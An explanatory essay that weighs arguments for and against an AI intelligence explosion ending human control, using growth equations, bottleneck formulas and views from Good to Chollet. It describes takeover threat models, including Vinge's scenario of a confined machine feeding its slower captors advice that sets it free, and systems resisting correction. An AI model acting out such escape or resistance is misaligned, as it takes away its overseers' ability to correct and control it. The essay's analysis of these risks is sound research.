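# Whether an intelligence explosion would break human control or is an overestimated expectation

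## What an intelligence explosion is and what the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The idea rests on a feedback loop. Building an AI system is intellectual work, so AI systems that are good at intellectual work can help build their successors, and better successors can help more. Some researchers think this loop could run so fast that people lose control of the AI systems. Others think it will be slow or weak, and that AI will change societies about as fast as electricity and the internet did.

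### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine would do it better than any person and could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

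People who quote the passage often drop that proviso, as Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The proviso is strange because the machine itself would have to tell people how to control it, which makes their safety depend on its good behaviour.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Researchers now use the word alignment for the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. In the 1965 paper, Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but he allowed that "the sign is uncertain", that is, its value could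 be negative.

In 1965, Good was on balance hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He had expected an explosion even when he was hopeful, but he changed his view of who would be in charge afterwards.

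The 1965 argument also has a gap. Even if an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, the new machine might be only slightly better, or the design work might be slow. If the improvements kept getting smaller or slower, there would be no explosion. Good came closest to addressing this problem in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody needs a machine as clever as a man, since there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He offered no evidence for this guess about how hard the next step would be.

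### From the Singularity to a rate of progress

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous as the Singularity, his word for the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster still, he said, would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In his view, AI was only one way to get there; the others were computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

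Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. In his view, a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also disagreed with Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who expected superhuman machines too but held that people could use them safely by building rules into them, or by confining them physically and examining what they produce. Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely devise, over some years of your own time, "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the rivals. The house analogy leaves out the possibility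 that the captors have fast machines of their own with which to check the advice.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a sharp acceleration in AI progress, driven by AI itself, that fits what would have been years of advances into "months or less". Their definition is based on the rate of progress, whereas Good's explosion begins once a machine surpasses every person at everything. An explosion in the newer sense could begin earlier, with systems that are very good at AI research and mediocre at much else. People could also, in principle, measure it. At ten times today's pace, for example, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. But Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet settled how to tell that an explosion has started.

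Two developments made this old speculation pressing in 2026. AI systems began writing most of the code at the companies that build them. And, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), leaders of those companies began asking governments, rivals and outside institutions for restraint they felt unable to impose alone. Twenty-two people wrote the September paper, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

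### Four terms that people run together

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a stricter definition, which requires that a system improve its own capacity to improve. This is the top level of the scale they adopt, and no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

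Much confusion in the news comes from this difference. Recursive self-improvement has begun in the broad sense but not yet in the stricter one. Anthropic used the stricter sense in a statement quoted by Der Spiegel in *The speed of light as the limit* (2026), which said that such systems do not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". The broad sense is more useful for following the dispute because it leaves open whether the loop keeps producing gains. Zhang and colleagues report, for example, that when a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds.

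An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop. It can happen only if each round of improvement adds enough, and follows the last one soon enough, for overall progress to speed up sharply.

Superintelligence is a level of ability at which an AI system far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. AI could reach this level through decades of steady work, without an explosion, and an explosion could stop before reaching it. Chan and colleagues think that systems could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they do so generally, which would give societies more time. Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which thinks in ways that no amount of speed would give a person. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast could live through a thousand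 years of dog life without arriving at any human insight.

A mathematical singularity is a feature of an equation. For example, suppose that an AI system's ability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. On a graph, the curve would climb towards a vertical line at the two-year mark and never get past it. If every doubling took a full year, the growth would be exponential and there would be no such line. Ord shows that a quantity can also outgrow every exponential without approaching a vertical line.

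He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use equations with a singularity expect them to fit for a while and then fail as some limit comes into play. The occasional objection that an explosion is impossible because infinite intelligence is impossible therefore fails. Progress that sped up a hundredfold and then levelled off would have no singularity, but it would be an intelligence explosion by any definition given here. Vinge's capital-S Singularity is a separate claim about history, that beyond a certain point people can no longer predict or direct events.

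### Software and hardware

AI improves through better software, which includes training methods, data and the organisation of research, and through more and better chips. A software-driven explosion would come from better software alone, running on roughly the existing stock of chips. Suppose a company's AI systems discover how to run an equally capable system with half the computation. The company can then run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips almost immediately, and set them to look for the next efficiency gain.

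The hardware route is slower. AI already helps to design chips and might one day run the robots that make them, but Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The software route would also be harder for outsiders to see. A new chip factory is hard to hide, but AI companies use their newest systems internally first and could automate a large part of their research without anyone outside knowing.

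A software-driven explosion could, however, be limited by computing power. Researchers, human or artificial, need it to test their ideas. If experiments must grow along with the systems they inform, a fixed stock of chips becomes a bottleneck, limiting overall progress even if the other steps in research speed up. No data yet exist to settle whether experiments must grow in this way.

### Three questions in one dispute

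Arguments about the intelligence explosion usually mix three questions: whether one will happen, whether it would end human control, and whether people could adapt in time. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective", common among people who work on AI safety, which holds that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformation of the world are all imminent. He observes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A critic can therefore agree with the direction of every claim but reject the timing.

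Whether an explosion will happen depends on how much each research advance helps with the next and what gets in the way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects the loop to produce superintelligence by 2030. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that none is imminent.

Human control means that people can, in practice, direct, monitor, correct and stop AI systems, and choose the course of their development. Whether people keep that control depends on alignment and oversight as well as on how fast AI improves.

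Adaptation depends on whether people and institutions can notice a change, decide what to do and act before the harm arrives. It can fail even when every machine obeys its owner. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. An attacker with a perfectly obedient AI system would benefit from that difference. Institutions could also be strained without a software loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if recursive self-improvement never takes hold.

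The best-known case for expecting none of this is the normal technology thesis of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), they class AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Such technologies have often been dangerous at first, until regulation caught up, and attack and defence have tended to settle into a new balance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer all three questions reassuringly, which may be why their thesis looks like a single claim. The table compares it with views that combine the answers differently.

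| Will an explosion happen? | Does human control survive? | Can people adapt in time? | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Hardly | Vinge |
| Yes, or at least superhuman machines soon | Yes, through rules and confinement | Left open | Drexler, as Vinge reports him |
| Possibly, and perhaps soon | At serious risk | Only with preparation in advance | Chan and colleagues |
| Not needed for very rapid change | Left open | With difficulty | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
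| No | Yes | Yes, as with earlier technologies | Narayanan and Kapoor, as Thompson reports them |
| No, or it hardly matters | It may erode anyway | Left open | Smith comes closest |

The bottom row needs some explanation. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says he has grown sceptical of a safety debate that revolves around this one event. He questions the debate's focus but does not forecast that control will erode. That forecast is easy to construct, though, from what Chan and colleagues write about automation. As people do less of the research themselves, they have fewer chances to spot problems and eventually lose the expertise to fix them. Automating the main functions of a state could likewise reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs. Faster automation makes both problems worse, but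 neither depends on speed. A company or a government could hand over its work gradually over twenty years and end up with no staff who know how to take it back.

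## The argument from rapid growth to lost control, premise by premise

In a gradual handover, people would have twenty years in which to notice what was happening. An intelligence explosion worries some researchers more because it would take that time away. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do AI research as well as people.
2. Recursive self-improvement will then feed itself strongly enough to accelerate AI progress.
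3. The resulting systems will far exceed people in the abilities that bring power.
4. The aims of those systems will not reliably be the ones people intended.
5. People must correct mistakes in those aims while correction is still possible, and rapid progress removes the time for it.

The conclusion is that people would lose control of AI systems.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The premises fall slightly short of the conclusion, establishing at most a serious risk. Premise 4 is about reliability, so a system could still end up with the right aims through luck or good training. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that a system with the wrong aims would act on them when people tried to correct it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that more resources or continued operation could help a system reach some other objective, but say it does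 not follow that every capable system must seek power or resist intervention.

Speed alone does not establish premise 5. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between capability and control as G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, G widens. But G can widen and still leave a safe margin, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe, and neither capability nor control has an agreed unit. Anyone who holds premise 5 therefore also has to show that control would fall below the level people need, even if overseers used the same AI tools to work faster.

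The conclusion could still hold if the first three premises were considerably weaker. AI systems do not have to match people at every part of AI research, as long as they do enough of it to speed up the whole. Growth in premise 2 does not have to accelerate for long. One burst that fitted five years of progress into six months might be enough, even if it had another cause, such as a huge new supply of chips. The systems in premise 3 do not have to beat people at everything. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more limited systems can be hard to control when companies deploy them at large scale or connect them to important decisions.

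The argument depends more on premises 4 and 5. If AI systems reliably had the aims people intended, there would be no mistake to correct, and the remaining danger would be people misusing obedient machines. If people had enough time, they could find and correct a wrong aim. Premise 4 can be weakened from "usually wrong" to "wrong once, in a system that matters", and premise 5 from no time to too little time, but the argument needs both.

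An argument with five premises can also look improbable. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33% chance. That is a fair way to assess this argument, but not the danger as a whole. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), several writers complain that readers mistake the case for catastrophic AI risk for a single chain of premises, when there are many possible paths to catastrophe. Refuting premise 2, for example, would not rule out the slow handover.

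### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers worked out the growth half of the argument in detail. In *The Singularity* (2010), he defines three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

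1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Therefore there will be AI++ before too long. Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters", which matters a good deal below.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these spans to be cautious, but they also mean that his conclusion could be true even if years of progress were never compressed into months. To argue for faster progress, he adds the assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design ever faster machines, since either could happen without the other. Hutter (2012) adds in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that when computing power explodes, what exactly speeds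 up determines who, if anyone, perceives an explosion of intelligence.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the objection that such a machine might lack a mind. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. That forecast now looks cautious, given how much of AI companies' code AI systems write.

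The second step looks like the least doubtful of the three. It depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because better copying only makes the copy more exact. Machine learning, which developers use to make today's systems, is extendible because people can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

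The third step makes Good's argument exact. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount δ. If every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, a long enough series ends in AI++. Whether each system can do so depends on whether increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give more than a hundredfold gain. But if the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

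The thesis only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Still, Chalmers gives little evidence for it. He thinks a 10% gain would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs. As an example, he suggests that the gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

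All of this treats intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on one scale, because they need a quantity that can grow. Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids this. It needs a capacity G such that systems with more G are proportionately better at building systems with G, and a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G, so that an explosion in G would also produce one in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to do science or wage war.

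This version separates two claims that are easily confused when both are described as being about "intelligence". The first, that G amplifies itself, is premise 2 of the argument about control. The second, that H rises with G, is a large part of premise 3. Chalmers regards the second claim as an open question, but he points out that H could rise indirectly, since a system that was good at design and bad at science could still build another that was good at science.

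He then sorts the things that could prevent an explosion:

- Structural obstacles would mean that no capacity amplifies itself for long. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would mean that G explodes but the abilities people care about do not follow.
- Manifestation obstacles, his "defeaters", would mean that people or machines could build better systems but do not. War, accidents or a shortage of resources might stop them. They might also not want to, or someone might prevent them.

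A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that "absent defeaters" meant absent anything that may get in the way, which would make the argument nearly empty. Chalmers's paper defines defeaters more narrowly and does not count diminishing returns among them, so if diminishing returns set in early, the third step is false.

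Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation or active prevention. People might decide to stop, or AI+ systems might see that creating their own successors was against their interests. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not prevent such research, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. He also suggests that developers could deliberately create a defeater by giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study each generation before allowing the next. This process might still lead to superintelligence, but people would have time to make corrections, contrary to premise 5.

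### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute premise 1. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes a strong form of premise 2, in which AI's intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by several orders of magnitude.

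He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind is unusual, so a prediction of it starts out improbable and needs a great deal of evidence. In a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the rapid growth of its time, world population reached infinity in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations was projecting that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This example is a good warning against extrapolating rapid growth, but it weakens premise 2 less if the argument needs only a short burst, which is a much less extraordinary prediction than a thousandfold rise.

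Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and a better angler does not change what is left. He cites falling research productivity in medicines, crops and computer chips. Many defenders of the explosion accept this and build it into their models. They can reply that advances in AI research also add to the research labour, since efficiency gains let a company run more automated researchers. Progress then speeds up if research labour grows faster than the difficulty does, which only measurement can show.

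The third reason is bottlenecks. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. But a tenfold acceleration of AI research would already be an intelligence explosion, so his example limits the size of an explosion without ruling one out. The objection would be much stronger if half of the process could not go faster, because the whole could then at most double in speed.

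He also suggests that long-studied algorithms, such as those for search, may be close to the best achievable. A later result suggests that long study is weak evidence for this. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found, with no human input, the core of a new method for a standard search problem in logic. The method is faster than many results in computer science had assumed possible. It may never speed up a training run, because the result concerns how running time grows on very large problems.

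Thorstad also cites physical limits. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These limits matter most for an explosion driven by better hardware. Physics would determine only how far a software-driven explosion went, and Chalmers doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit.

The last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This evidence depends heavily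 on the choice of units. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, equal increases in rating multiply a player's expected odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Premise 2 is about how much AI research speeds up, which neither ratings nor transistor counts measure.

Thorstad is more convincing on the proportionality thesis. The Turing example comes from the start of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful, so it is not evidence about later returns. Using it also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Thorstad finds a related fault in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that improvement becomes easier as a system becomes more capable. He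 supports this by supposing that capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, but keeping up the doublings in chips took about eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, in *Rebooting the Singularity*, reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They are right about premise 2, which requires only that progress accelerate enough to outpace attempts at correction. But weakening premise 2 leaves more to prove under premises 3 and 5, for reasons Thorstad gives. If powerful systems arrive more slowly, competitors and governments have longer to react, and one system is less likely to dominate. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to show in detail how they could overpower humanity.

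El Louadi (2025) raises a blunter objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which reviewed the record up to November 2025 and found no case of sustained self-improvement. Gains levelled off after one or two rounds of self-improvement, people had conceived every major new architecture, and models improved smoothly, as predicted from growing computation. He also compared rising research budgets with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. That comparison proves little, because gains must shrink as models approach the test's maximum score.

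The smooth curve was better evidence for the critics, but it did not stay smooth. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluator METR (2026) calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Critics can no longer argue that there has been no acceleration, although the calculation does not establish that AI caused it.

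### Chollet's objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, disputes premises 2 and 3 together in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of recursive self-improvement, quotes and answers the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

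Chollet holds that intelligence is situated, meaning it is always skill at particular problems, in a particular body, environment and culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up outside human culture do not acquire language, and people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. If he is right, improving an AI system's "brain" alone would add little to its power.

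He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives worlds without any patterns the same weight as worlds like ours. Three predictors of coin flips differ in how general they are. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so it can learn the bias of any coin. The third is a person, who can also notice that heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule cannot do. In a world with patterns, each predictor is more general than the one before it, and the theorem does not rule out one more general than a person.

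Yudkowsky argues that people with exceptional IQs are poor evidence of what a differently designed mind could do, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Even the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets, but humans can. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human culture had learned about the game. A machine can therefore sometimes do without human culture. But Go has exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can simulate the whole game. Chollet's point holds up better where a system has to wait for the outside world to respond.

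Chollet later designed the ARC tests, which measure how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that, on the second version, language models such as GPT-4.5 scored 0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 1 to 2%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version and 70.3% on the standard setup of the third, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra's scores make it hard to maintain that AI is only good at tasks it has practised, though they do not show one system building a better one.

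Chollet's other main claim, that self-improving systems are common and do not explode, has held up better. Science produces better tools, and better tools produce more science, yet he judges that physics made no more progress from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explains that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He does not count the growing number of papers as acceleration, since it mostly reflects the resources science consumes.

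Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, without offering evidence. His better answer is that the feedback loop in science is slower than the one in AI. A discovery in physics does not produce more physicists. Each new researcher takes decades to grow up and train, and has to relearn what the last generation knew, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the chips. Yudkowsky also allows for bottlenecks, but he guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, with access only to computers, might still speed up progress by a factor of 50.

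Chollet wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. So a field can speed up abruptly when skilled thinking becomes plentiful. But mathematics is an easy case, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof. AI research also needs chips and time for experiments, so Chollet's bottlenecks could still hold back the loop in premise 2.

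## How fast an explosion could go

Whether bottlenecks hold the loop back depends partly on how fast research labour grows compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find. Economists have an equation for this, which they first applied to research done by people. Readers only need to know what a growth rate is to follow it.

### The research equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many equally able automated researchers on the same chips. The expression dA/dt means the amount by which A rises per month or year, and dividing it by A gives the growth rate. In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues begin with

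dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the amount of research labour, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can sustain.

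Once AI does all the research, labour rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that sets the starting pace. Now suppose A doubles. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β, so the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). That factor is above 1 only if λ is larger than β, in which case every doubling comes sooner than the one before. If the two are equal, the doublings are evenly spaced. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last.

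Papers on this subject define r differently. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 under either definition, but with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, r is 1.5 for Chan and colleagues and 1.2 for Ord. From here on, r means λ/β, the returns to research effort.

The step from better software to more labour is simplest when A measures how efficiently a system runs. If A measures how efficiently a company can train a system, progress makes the researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues then have to treat gains in capability as proportional gains in headcount, an assumption they concede is questionable. Ord points out that the equation describes a "labour explosion", since the researchers multiply without getting smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems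 could also work on raising their own intelligence. The bound would be safer if the equation accounted for computing power, which may run short.

### Seventeen months or six years

In one example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of rough estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31 and takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training. The next doubling takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and the ninth about half a month. After all nine, which take about 17 months, A has risen 512-fold and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

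A small change in λ − β makes a large difference. The second and third rows of the table are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

| λ − β | Ninth doubling takes | All nine doublings take | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 0 (illustration) | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | The same |
| −0.2 (illustration) | 13.6 months | 75 months | Less than a third as fast |

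The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their progress by 2.6. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, r stays at about 1.39 and the pace still rises tenfold, but that takes about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply.

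The 17-month figure also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump, possibly a big one, when AI systems first replace human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In tests, models generated about half a million tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, those chips could do the daily work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ.

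A jump like this could produce an intelligence explosion even with r below 1. In the row with λ − β at −0.2, if automation makes research ten times faster on the first day, the nine doublings take seven and a half months instead of 75. Progress would slow down the whole time, but people would still have to deal with advances that would take more than three years at today's pace.

### Why twenty million researchers may not help much

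The jump might be much smaller than we would expect from the headcount. The equation allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers are added, which Trammell (2026) argues is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. In AI research, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but do not make each run shorter.

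Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of automated researchers, the usual calculation still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it grows only exponentially, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

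Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI research. Machines should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share their results without years of training. But the copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one, and especially for when it would happen, is incomplete. Researchers could learn more by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

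### The bottleneck formula

Some steps may also stay slow because AI cannot do them, or because people insist on doing them. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to nine, the other ten remain, and the project takes 19 days, which is a little over five times faster. If the 90 days shrank to nothing, the speed-up would reach Thorstad's limit of ten times.

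| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 50 times | 100 times |

Once the automated steps are fast, making them faster hardly helps. Going from 90% to 99% of the work helps a great deal.

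AI companies already run into bottlenecks of this kind. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers submitted so much more code with AI's help that human review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic also uses an automated code reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Replacing the human reviewers altogether would remove the bottleneck, but it would also remove some human control, because reviewers are among the people who might notice that something is wrong with the code.

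The formula describes one moment, and the slow share can shrink as AI learns to do more of the work. Bottlenecks can also appear partway through an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this would produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process soon uses nearly all the computation. A process may also be close to its limit. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no improvement can more than double that figure. A few months of acceleration are therefore weak evidence that it will continue for years.

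### Generation time and the singularity theorem

If the doublings in the 17-month example kept shortening by the same proportion, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. This is a mathematical singularity, and every version of the equation with r above 1 has one. Ord shows that the singularity comes largely from two modelling choices.

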